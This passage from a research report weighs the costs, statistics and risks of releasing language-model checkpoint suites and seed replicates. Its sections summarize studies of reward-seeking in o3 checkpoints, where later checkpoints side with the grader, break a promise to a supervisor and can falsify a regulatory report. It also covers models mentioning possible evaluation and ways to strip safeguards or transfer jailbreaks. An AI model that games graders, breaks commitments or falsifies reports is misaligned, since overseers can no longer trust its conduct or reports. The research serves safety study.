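The checkpoints did worse in every comparison. On the general benchmarks the gap is only about a third of a point, which a change of seed could easily produce. The gaps on MATH are much larger, but they come from single runs. The 40-billion-token checkpoint also did worse than the 20-billion-token one on both levels. More training should not lower scores, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

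Qi and colleagues attribute the lag mainly to the learning rate, which was still high when the checkpoints were saved. A model with one weight shows why this matters. Suppose the best value of the weight w is 0 and the loss is λw²/2. Each batch gives a gradient that is correct on average but has a random error with variance σ². At a constant learning rate η, the weight never settles at 0 but keeps bouncing around it. For small η, the bouncing adds an average loss of about

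$$\text{extra loss} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

Halving the learning rate therefore halves the extra loss, but it also slows learning, so developers lower the rate gradually. A common choice is the cosine schedule, in which the rate after a fraction x of the run is

$$\eta(x) = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{1 + \cos(\pi x)}{2}$$

On this schedule, the learning rate is still at 96% of its peak after 20 of 160 billion tokens, and at 85% after 40 billion. A run planned for 20 or 40 billion tokens would have lowered its rate almost to zero by then.

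### What small models predict

DataDecide's results are more encouraging. For each of the 300 possible pairs of its 25 corpora, Magnusson and colleagues tested whether the corpus that gave the better 150M model also gave the better 1B model, averaged over three seeds. It did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In this suite, a 150M model takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B model. Checkpoints from partway through a run predicted the winner as well as finished models that had used the same compute.

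This is compatible with EvoLM because the two studies asked different questions. Let s be the score a finished model would get and δ the amount by which a checkpoint falls short of it. Comparing checkpoints trained on corpora A and B gives

$$(s_A - \delta_A) - (s_B - \delta_B) = (s_A - s_B) - (\delta_A - \delta_B)$$

If both checkpoints fall short by the same amount, the better corpus still ranks higher. DataDecide's comparisons are therefore wrong only if the shortfall differs enough between corpora to reverse their order, whereas EvoLM measured the shortfall itself. Magnusson and colleagues used checkpoints to compare corpora, but when predicting a larger model's loss they fitted their curves only to finished models, because a checkpoint's loss depends on its place in the learning-rate schedule.

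Small models and unfinished runs can help decide which of two recipes is better, even if they are poor guides to how well a large model will do. But this depends on the small models having some of the ability being tested. On ARC Easy, a science test, the better recipe could be predicted with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1B runs. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, small models gave almost no information until they reached a certain amount of compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the 1B runs predicted better than chance. A safety failure that small models never show could be as hard to predict as BoolQ.

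A more sensitive measurement can sometimes help. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. This let them predict more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the programming test HumanEval, with 0.01% of the compute. Researchers could likewise measure the probability of a harmful answer in models that hardly ever produce one, though these results don't show that this would work for safety failures.

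The range of sizes is also narrow. Going from 150M to 1B multiplies the compute by about 44, while LLM360's 65B model, K2, took about 900 times as much compute as one of DataDecide's 1B models. A ranking that holds over the smaller range may not hold over the larger one. In EvoLM, 1B and 4B models did about equally well in mathematics after 80 billion tokens of pretraining and the same fine-tuning. With 160 billion tokens, taking each model's most common answer out of 16, the 4B model scored 26.4% and the 1B model 14.2%. A poor 4B run at 80 billion tokens may have exaggerated the change, but the larger model's advantage did not appear at the smaller budget.

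### Reward-seeking in o3's checkpoints

Checkpoints from a frontier company can show how a worrying behaviour develops in a model capable of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead, which the paper calls reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

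To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues gave the model false beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared how often the two copies used the style:

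$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the share of answers that use style f. In the first term, the grader G prefers f and the other party D opposes it, and in the second, their preferences are reversed. For example, if a model uses double quotes 70% of the time when it believes the grader prefers them and 30% when it believes OpenAI's leadership does, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

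The coding experiments used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three styles and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law). On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so better learning of the documents probably doesn't fully explain the rise. Of the four evaluations examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

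Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. After training on documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so it already behaved as though the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

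Testing only the finished model could not have revealed this change. But the study cannot show that another run of the same recipe would change the same way. For the coding styles, Højmark and colleagues estimate a probability of 1.000 (rounded) that the average gap rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints. That estimate accounts for randomness in the sampled answers but not in the training run. They acknowledge that they studied a single run, which also had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

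### Who could repeat the work

OpenAI ran the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The team has published its documents, but outsiders cannot download the o3 checkpoints. They can, however, apply the method to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights. Højmark and colleagues found that this model already favoured the grader by an average of 33 points on one coding style. After Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests, the gap rose to 86 points. Outsiders can therefore study reward-seeking in a large public model, but they cannot tell from the finished weights when in training it developed.

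The best public test of the o3 result, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Its code, documents and outputs are public, so others can check the work. But the answer in the post's full title, "No", is too confident. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method needs adjusting. OLMo 3 and o3 were also trained differently, and there is only one run of each. The disagreement could therefore come from the method, the training recipe or chance.

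In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate another OpenAI finding, that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves a model's behaviour in other situations. Because OpenAI had not published its training data, they made their own. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their data was not good enough to improve those models or because the models had less room to improve. They have released their checkpoints. Both attempts show that outsiders can test whether a frontier finding holds elsewhere, but that outsiders have trouble explaining a failure without the original models or data.

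OpenAI's post about the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to catch some problems. In November, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI assessing models throughout training, a form of structured access. By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had limited that access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

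### Public records of post-training

OLMo 3 has the most useful public record of post-training. One group used it to track how often a 32B model's written reasoning includes a statement that it may be under test. They gave each checkpoint 444 prompts from safety benchmarks, sampled eight answers to each and had another language model judge the reasoning. The rate stayed at about 1% during the main stage of pretraining. It rose sharply in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and fell after a stage that trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. It then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

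The public training data helped explain part of this pattern. On prompts shared by the two earlier stages, 21% of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the next stage. The model probably learned the habit by imitation. The group could not look for a similar cause in reinforcement learning, because Ai2 had not published the answers the model generated during that stage.

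Readers could also check the results, and they noticed that the finished base model had a rate of about 15%, far above the 1% at the end of the main pretraining stage. They ran the group's code on more of OLMo's checkpoints and traced most of the jump to a stage that trains the model on long texts. The group cautions that frontier models may develop differently. Still, the study supports part of the original objection, because the small suites have no post-training checkpoints and could not have shown any of these later changes.

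Other public releases each cover part of post-training. cbai-eval-awareness's *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides five checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in the original data order. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continues the reinforcement learning of Ai2's 7B reasoning model for one more pass through the data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code* page describes a 7B model that Ai2 released in December 2025 for reinforcement learning research. Ai2 trained it from a base model, so researchers can study reinforcement learning without the effects of earlier post-training.

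Qi and colleagues have also released EvoLM, a suite of more than 100 models with 1B and 4B parameters, along with the training data for every stage up to reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that findings about a base model may not hold after post-training. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics helped models more if they had first been trained on enough mathematical text, and it made a model without that earlier training worse on some measures. However, EvoLM compares amounts and kinds of training, not seeds, and does not study safety training.

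None of these releases contains replicates of a reinforcement learning run. Much of the public evidence on post-training also depends on Ai2. On Ai2's website, a researcher named Seo says that no other sufficiently good language model comes with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. K2 is an exception, at least for pretraining, but few developers publish as much as Ai2 does.

### Chance in reinforcement learning

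Seeds may matter more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model generates the answers it learns from. Suppose a model uses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise, and the strategies earn average rewards r_A and r_B. In a simple form of reinforcement learning with learning rate η, the expected change in the log-odds of A at each step is

$$\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

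This change is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01, so even a successful strategy spreads slowly while it is rare. A real run also samples a limited number of answers. If it samples 64 per step, a strategy that the model uses once in a thousand answers will appear in only about 6% of steps. Two runs could therefore pick up the same strategy at quite different times.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how far runs can diverge. In what Zhong describes as a toy project, he repeated reinforcement learning on a 2B chat model, with 30 seeds for each of two setups. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but every one ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. These runs probably exaggerate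 the usual effect of seeds, because the model chose its own reward without any criteria, so an early accident could reinforce itself. A grader that checks whether answers are correct would limit such drift.

A theory of these dynamics could make small models more informative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to study one such pressure and presented the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a model trains for 1,000 steps in one environment, a trick that works only there can be useful at every step. When those steps are spread across 100 environments, each such trick is useful for only about 10 of them, while working out what the grader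 rewards can help throughout.

Outsiders can test this hypothesis without a frontier company's checkpoints by training copies of an open model on few or many environments. If it holds in open models of several sizes, that would be better evidence about frontier models than the rate of reward-seeking in any one small model. Each condition needs several seeds, because otherwise chance differences between runs could look like an effect of variety. The replicates can share their pretraining, since the experiment concerns only reinforcement learning. Repeating the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 7B with several seeds, and saving checkpoints throughout, would do more to answer the objection about scale than adding base models at 410M.

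## What a suite costs and how many seeds it needs

A developer who is already training a model can save its checkpoints for little more than the price of storage, but each replicate costs as much as another training run. A developer with no money for replicates may therefore still be able to afford a full set of checkpoints.

The cost estimates below assume $2 for an hour on one graphics processor (a GPU-hour) and $20 to store a terabyte for a month. Both are round figures for illustration. Real prices vary by chip, provider and contract, and the totals scale with them.

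### Saving checkpoints

The space a suite takes up is

$$\text{storage} = \text{runs} \times \text{checkpoints per run} \times N \times b$$

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bytes per parameter, usually 2. One checkpoint of a 7B model therefore takes 14 gigabytes. With Pythia's 154 checkpoints per run, one 7B run takes about 2.2 terabytes and ten take 21.6, which would cost about $430 a month to store.

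Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's state. In a common setup, this adds 12 bytes per parameter, for a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages. The ten runs would then take 151 terabytes and cost about $3,000 a month to store. Developers can reduce this by saving the optimizer's state at only a few steps, since testing a model requires only its weights.

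Saving checkpoints also interrupts training, but only briefly. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models, each for about 60 hours on 256 A100 GPUs. Even if training had stopped for a full minute at each of 154 checkpoints, a run would have taken about 4% longer.

Unsaved checkpoints cannot be recovered by retraining, because runs do not reproduce exactly. *The MultiBERTs* released 165 checkpoints, about 68 gigabytes in total, but 20 of its 25 runs have only a final checkpoint. Saving 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of those 20 runs, as it did for the other five, would have added about 230 gigabytes at the same size per checkpoint, which fits on a laptop. Each run took 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips.

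Using the checkpoints can cost more than storing them. Madaan and colleagues needed 28 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for three and a half hours) to run 13 benchmarks on one checkpoint. At that rate, testing their 210 checkpoints takes about 5,900 GPU-hours, more than a third of the GPU-hours needed to train one of the models. Testing 154 checkpoints from each run would take 43,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as three more training runs. This is why van der Wal and colleagues tested only some of their checkpoints, mostly every ten-thousandth step after the early part of training. A dense set of checkpoints is still useful because different researchers need different steps.

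### The price of another run

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Dividing C by the speed that the GPUs reach in practice gives the GPU time. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

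Researchers have also reported what some runs and projects actually used:

| Work | GPU time | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 1B rerun by Chang and colleagues | about 745 H200-hours | $1,500 |
| Everything in Chang and colleagues' study | 11,397 H200-hours | $23,000 |
| One 7B run by Madaan and colleagues | about 15,300 A100-hours | $31,000 |
| All ten of those 7B runs | about 153,000 A100-hours | $306,000 |
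| DataDecide | about 820,000 H100-hours | $1.6 million |

The formula is roughly right for single runs. It estimates about 19,600 A100-hours for a 7B run by Madaan and colleagues if the GPUs reach 40% of their peak. The actual figure was lower because the GPUs reached about half of their peak. For the 1B rerun by Chang and colleagues, the formula gives about 490 hours, and the actual figure was 1.5 times that.

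For DataDecide, the formula's estimate is far too low. Each of the 75 runs at 1B takes about 7 × 10^20 operations, so they should need about 36,000 H100-hours in total. Three complete runs at all the smaller sizes would bring the total to only about 66,000. Magnusson and colleagues report more than twelve times that for their pretraining experiments but do not break the figure down. Small models often use GPUs inefficiently, and the reported total may also include failed runs and preliminary experiments. In Chang and colleagues' study, pretraining took only about a quarter of the GPU time, and post-training took most of the rest. Developers who budget for a suite from the formula alone could run out of money long before they finish. A safer method is to complete one run, measure what it cost and add a wide margin.

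The formula is still useful for comparing options. The largest replicated models in Marin's Delphi suite took about 10^22 operations each, or about 7,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak. Going from three seeds to ten at that size would take about 49,000 more H100-hours, or $97,000. Replicating LLM360's 65B model, K2, once would take about 380,000 H100-hours, or $760,000, and would provide only one pair of runs to compare.

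In 2023, Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. They called this "ruinously expensive" and decided one copy of each model would have more impact. If their estimate covered all ten Pythia sizes, the formula now gives about 770,000 H100-hours, or $1.5 million, before any margin. The price has probably fallen a lot, but is still roughly what DataDecide cost.

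### How many runs are enough

If scores from different runs of a recipe have a standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Chang and colleagues measured how often safety-trained 1B models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, which is how far it would typically be from the average of a very large number of runs of the same recipe. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of three. Reducing it to one point would take twelve runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so the first few extra seeds help most.

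Comparing two recipes takes more runs, because both averages are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe. With Chang and colleagues' figure for σ, this is two runs for a difference of ten points, eight for five points and 21 for three points. The smallest of these numbers are optimistic, since the formula assumes that the researcher already knows σ.

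*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random data orders for each mixture, and compared the loss on held-out text. At the lowest of three learning rates, the difference between the mixtures was 1.43 times the standard deviation between data orders, and comparing one run of each picked the worse mixture 16.5% of the time. At the highest learning rate, the difference was only 0.30 standard deviations and the error rate was 43.7%, close to the 50% expected from chance. By the formula above, a reliable comparison would take eight runs per mixture at the lowest learning rate and about 170 at the highest. The better mixture also changed with the learning rate, so more runs at one learning rate would not have shown which mixture is better in general.

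The number of runs needed also depends on the test. Madaan and colleagues found a standard deviation between seeds of 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 points therefore takes one or two runs on HellaSwag and 116 on COPA. Shortening a test to save money can raise the total cost by requiring more runs. When Madaan and colleagues used a published selection of 100 HellaSwag questions, the standard deviation rose to 2.06 points, so matching the full test's precision would take almost a hundred times as many runs.

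A suite for studying variation between seeds needs more seeds than one for measuring an average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to more than six times the measured value with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Researchers with few seeds per recipe can pool the recipes if they assume that scores vary equally between seeds in each one. Chang and colleagues did this with DataDecide's 150M models, estimating a standard deviation from 25 groups of three runs.

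Detecting rare failures also takes more seeds. If one run in five fails, as in PolyPythias at 410M, three runs have only a 49% chance of including at least one failure, and ten runs have an 89% chance. If none of ten runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

For a general-purpose suite, three seeds are a reasonable minimum for comparing averages, and ten are much better for studying how runs differ. Each seed beyond ten usually adds little.

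### The multi-bootstrap

A finite set of test questions adds uncertainty too. Roughly, the variance of an average score is

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{n_{\text{runs}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{n_{\text{questions}}}$$

More runs reduce only the first term. *The MultiBERTs* introduced the multi-bootstrap, which accounts for both. With 25 runs, a researcher draws 25 at random with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The researcher draws the test questions in the same way, averages the drawn runs' scores on the drawn questions, and repeats the procedure, for example 1,000 times. The spread of these averages estimates the combined uncertainty from both sources.

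To compare two training methods, the researcher calculates the difference between them in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the apparent improvement disappears or reverses. If the researcher has modified each run, for instance by training it further, each repetition uses the same runs before and after the change. This pairing removes much of the variation between runs, so the researcher can detect an effect smaller than the differences among the suite's models.

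Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's results for 60 occupations and the real gender balance of those occupations. Among the 25 original BERT models, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.001. Someone who compared one original model with one unrelated modified model could easily have found no improvement.

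They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text to see whether this reduced bias further. Average bias was lower, at 0.192 against 0.256 for the models with extra training. Drawing only the runs at random gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence, but drawing only the occupations gave 0.053 and drawing both gave 0.132. The main weakness was the small number of occupations, so testing more of them would have helped more than training more models, and cost far less.

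The multi-bootstrap works poorly with very few runs. With three, one resample in nine contains the same run three times, and on average the estimated variance between runs is only two-thirds of the true value. With DataDecide's three seeds, its error bars are therefore likely to be too narrow.

### Cheaper designs

Adding seeds only at small sizes, as PolyPythias did, saves money. By the formula, its 45 new runs took about half as much compute as the single Pythia-12B run, although small models probably used the hardware less efficiently. This design gives good estimates of variation at small sizes but none at large ones. Both failed runs occurred at 410M, the largest size in the suite, which shows the risk of extrapolating to larger models.

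Other designs save compute at a single model size. The table compares their compute, in units of one complete pretraining run. The last row uses Chang and colleagues' measurements for 1B models, where post-training took about 30 H200-hours per model, or 4% of a pretraining run.

| Design | Compute | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten complete runs | 10 | Variation at other sizes |
| One complete run and nine stopped at 25% | 3.25 | Differences that arise later in training |
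| One complete run and nine branches from its 90% point | 1.9 | Effects of initialization and of the order of earlier data |
| One pretraining run, post-trained ten times | 1.4 | Any variation from pretraining |

Stopping runs early works for questions about early learning, such as when induction heads form. It does not show how much the finished models would differ, because an unfinished run still has a high learning rate and could go wrong later. The PolyPythias training maps cannot reliably predict those differences from early checkpoints, because they predicted the outcome reliably only near the end of training.

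Even a late branch can show that a safety result is fragile. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one run differed only in the last 1% of their training text, yet refused differently after identical post-training. But branches vary less than independent runs do, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a result would hold in an independent run.

Repeated post-training has a similar limit. In Chang and colleagues' models, differences between pretraining runs accounted for a little over 60% of the variance in refusal rates within a recipe, although the estimate is imprecise. Even an unlimited number of post-training seeds on one base model would therefore reduce the standard error only from 3.44 points to about 2.7. Three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each would reduce it further.

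Developers can estimate the noise in benchmark scores from a single run with the method of Heineman and colleagues, who considered the variation between seeds too expensive to measure in large models. But checking the method required replicate runs at 1B, so it still depends on someone having trained them.

### Whether later studies repay the cost

Some small suites have already saved as much compute as they took to train. Yahia and colleagues used all ten 410M models in PolyPythias, which account for about 60% of the compute for the suite's 50 runs (including the five original Pythia runs). Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at every size, which account for half of the compute. If each team had trained these models itself, the two together would have used more compute than the whole suite took. They might have trained fewer models, or none, so this comparison overstates the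 compute saved. But it also leaves out the value of studies that would not have happened without the suite.

Chang and colleagues would have needed about 56,000 H200-hours to train 75 models at 1B themselves, nearly five times what they spent on their entire project. It would take about fifteen studies that each avoided this much training to match DataDecide's 820,000 hours. However, the Allen Institute for AI built the suite for its own research on training data, so the extra cost of letting others use it was much smaller than the total.

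Researchers with little money often cut extra seeds first. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) compared three optimizers on 2.7B models but did not repeat any run with another seed because of the cost, so it reports no confidence intervals. A public suite of other models of that size could have given the researchers a rough idea of how large a difference chance alone produces. This estimate would have been better than none, though less reliable than their own replicates, since variation differs between training setups.

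At 7B, the case for building a new suite depends much more on demand. Ten replicates like those of Madaan and colleagues would cost about $306,000 before any margin, a poor investment if only one or two teams used them. Releasing existing replicates would cost far less. The 210 checkpoints that Madaan and colleagues saved would take up about 2.9 terabytes as plain weights and cost about $60 a month to store, but they remain unavailable. Chang and colleagues stopped their own comparison at 1B, citing the cost of training larger models.

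## Risks of releasing checkpoints

Anyone who downloads a finished open-weight model can copy it, alter it and run it without the developer knowing. A developer who publishes such a model has therefore accepted those risks before deciding whether to release a suite. The added risk from releasing the earlier checkpoints and the replicates depends on the model's capabilities and on what people can already download.

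### The marginal-risk test

The usual way to judge an open release is to compare it with existing alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The analyst specifies a threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

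The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. OpenAI used it for the gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the gpt-oss models with closed models and three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little about an open-weight model after publishing it.

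For a suite, the total added risk has two parts:

$$\text{added risk} = \big[R(F) - R(0)\big] + \big[R(F+S) - R(F)\big]$$

R(0) is the risk if the developer releases nothing, R(F) is the risk if it releases only the final weights, and R(F+S) is the risk if it also releases the rest of the suite. The first bracket is the risk added by releasing the final weights, which is the ordinary question about open weights, and the second is the risk added by the rest of the suite.

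Estimates of marginal risk often rest on thin evidence. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Twenty releases that each raised the risk by 2% would together raise it by 49%, though no single increase would look important.

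### Checkpoints without safety training

The main public suites consist of base models, which have never learned to refuse harmful requests. This would matter more if refusals in open-weight models were hard to remove, but Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of public text models modified specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do, rather than by how it behaves when released. A developer who has judged the final weights this way has already considered most of the risk from the base checkpoint.

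The risk also depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capabilities in larger models. A 1B model has few such capabilities for safeguards to block.

Attackers could also practise on a public replicate before attacking a similar model that a company has deployed. Chang and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks that worked on one model also worked on others, and their results suggest that a replicate would help attackers little. When a prompt reliably got past the refusals of one 1B model, it also did so for 60.9% of replicates, compared with 58.7% of models pretrained on different text. For a second model built from the same pretraining run, the figure was 75.0%. If larger models behave similarly, a checkpoint from the deployed model's own run would help attackers more than a replicate would.

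Chang and colleagues published the weights of their safety-trained models and a label for each prompt, but not the responses, some of which comply with harmful requests. The labels identify each prompt only by number and source, and all the prompts come from published collections. The researchers argue that the release adds little risk because they built the models from public parts, so "anyone with the compute could train such models". Pretraining one costs only about $1,500.

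This argument is convincing because someone who wants a 1B model without safeguards can use any similar model. Withholding the responses offers limited protection because anyone with the weights can generate more, but it avoids handing out a ready-made collection of harmful text.

### Checkpoints from before a safety step

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, which is called unlearning. If they also publish a checkpoint from before unlearning, people can use that checkpoint instead, or compare the two to see what changed. Safety researchers want to make the same comparison to find out whether the knowledge is really gone.

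Releasing a checkpoint from before unlearning was applied often adds little risk at present, because unlearning is unreliable. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that light fine-tuning on unrelated text has defeated leading methods. As safeguards improve, releasing checkpoints that predate them will become riskier.

Filtering the pretraining text avoids this problem, because if a model never learns dangerous information, its earlier checkpoints don't contain it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with text related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,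 so developers have to combine filtering with other defences. The project released a suite of 6.9B-parameter models with different combinations of filtering and post-training safeguards, so other researchers can test how well each combination works.

Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering is better at keeping a whole scientific field out of a model than at removing narrow topics or preventing general behaviours such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of how to defend them. Filtering can also remove many harmless documents.

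A developer who relies on filtering training data has to apply the filter from the first step of every run in a suite. Researchers would learn more if the suite also included an unfiltered run for comparison, but that model would have the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out. Releasing it is a reasonable trade at 1B parameters, but releasing an unfiltered frontier model would defeat the purpose of filtering.

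### Personal and copyrighted text

A suite can expose more of its training text than a single model. Wei and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive text early in training, but a checkpoint saved soon afterwards may still recite it. Publishing that checkpoint would then undo the protection.

Replicates also give each passage more chances to be memorized. If every run has an independent probability q of memorizing a passage, the probability that at least one of n runs does so is

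$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each run has a 10% chance of memorizing a given passage, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs memorizes it is 65%. The real increase is probably smaller because runs tend to memorize many of the same passages.

The risk of people extracting training text from released checkpoints depends on whether that text is already public. Someone looking for a passage from the Pile can search the Pile itself, so models trained on it add little risk. But if a company trained its models on private messages or unpublished documents, the models may be outsiders' only way to recover that text.

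Publishing the training text can be as contentious as publishing the models, as the Pile's legal history shows. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In 2023, a website that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Authors also sued companies that had trained on the books. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in favour of Meta, which had used Books3 and other pirated copies to train its Llama models. The judge noted that the models would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the thirteen authors' books. But the ruling rested largely on the authors' failure to show that Meta had harmed the market for their books, and it left open the possibility that other authors could show this.

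A suite that includes its shuffled training text, as PolyPythias does, also redistributes any disputed material in that text. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing only a list of document identifiers in training order, which researchers with their own copy of the text could use to reconstruct each run. They can also choose less contentious text, such as the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed works that EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025. Neither measure removes personal information from the text.

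### Competitors and capability research

Checkpoints could show a competitor how quickly a model gained each ability and roughly when the developer changed the training data. A METR evaluator who writes for Planned Obsolescence thinks that if all frontier research were opened to outsiders, companies would lose "ludicrously valuable IP" and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Opening all research would also expose code, model designs and experiments, so checkpoints alone would reveal less, though it is hard to say how much less. This concern does not apply to developers such as Marin and the Allen Institute for AI, which already publish their recipes.

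Public suites could also speed up capability research, since developers built DataDecide and Delphi for that kind of research. But companies that train frontier models can easily afford to run such experiments themselves, so the suites are more useful to academics and smaller developers.

In a 2023 essay, Beren, who writes about AI alignment, argues that open models help alignment research more than capability research, so restricting them would slow alignment research more. Interpretability and most alignment methods require access to a model's weights or activations. Capability researchers can often make progress by collecting data, testing architectures or building products on models they can only query. Beren adds that academics and hobbyists greatly outnumber the safety teams at large companies and work on more varied projects.

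Beren's argument depends on open models staying well behind those of the leading companies. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail by 6 to 12 months, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the gap as closing rapidly. The shrinking gap weakens the argument as applied to the largest open-weight models, but not to a suite of 1B models, which is years behind.

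### Releases that cannot be recalled

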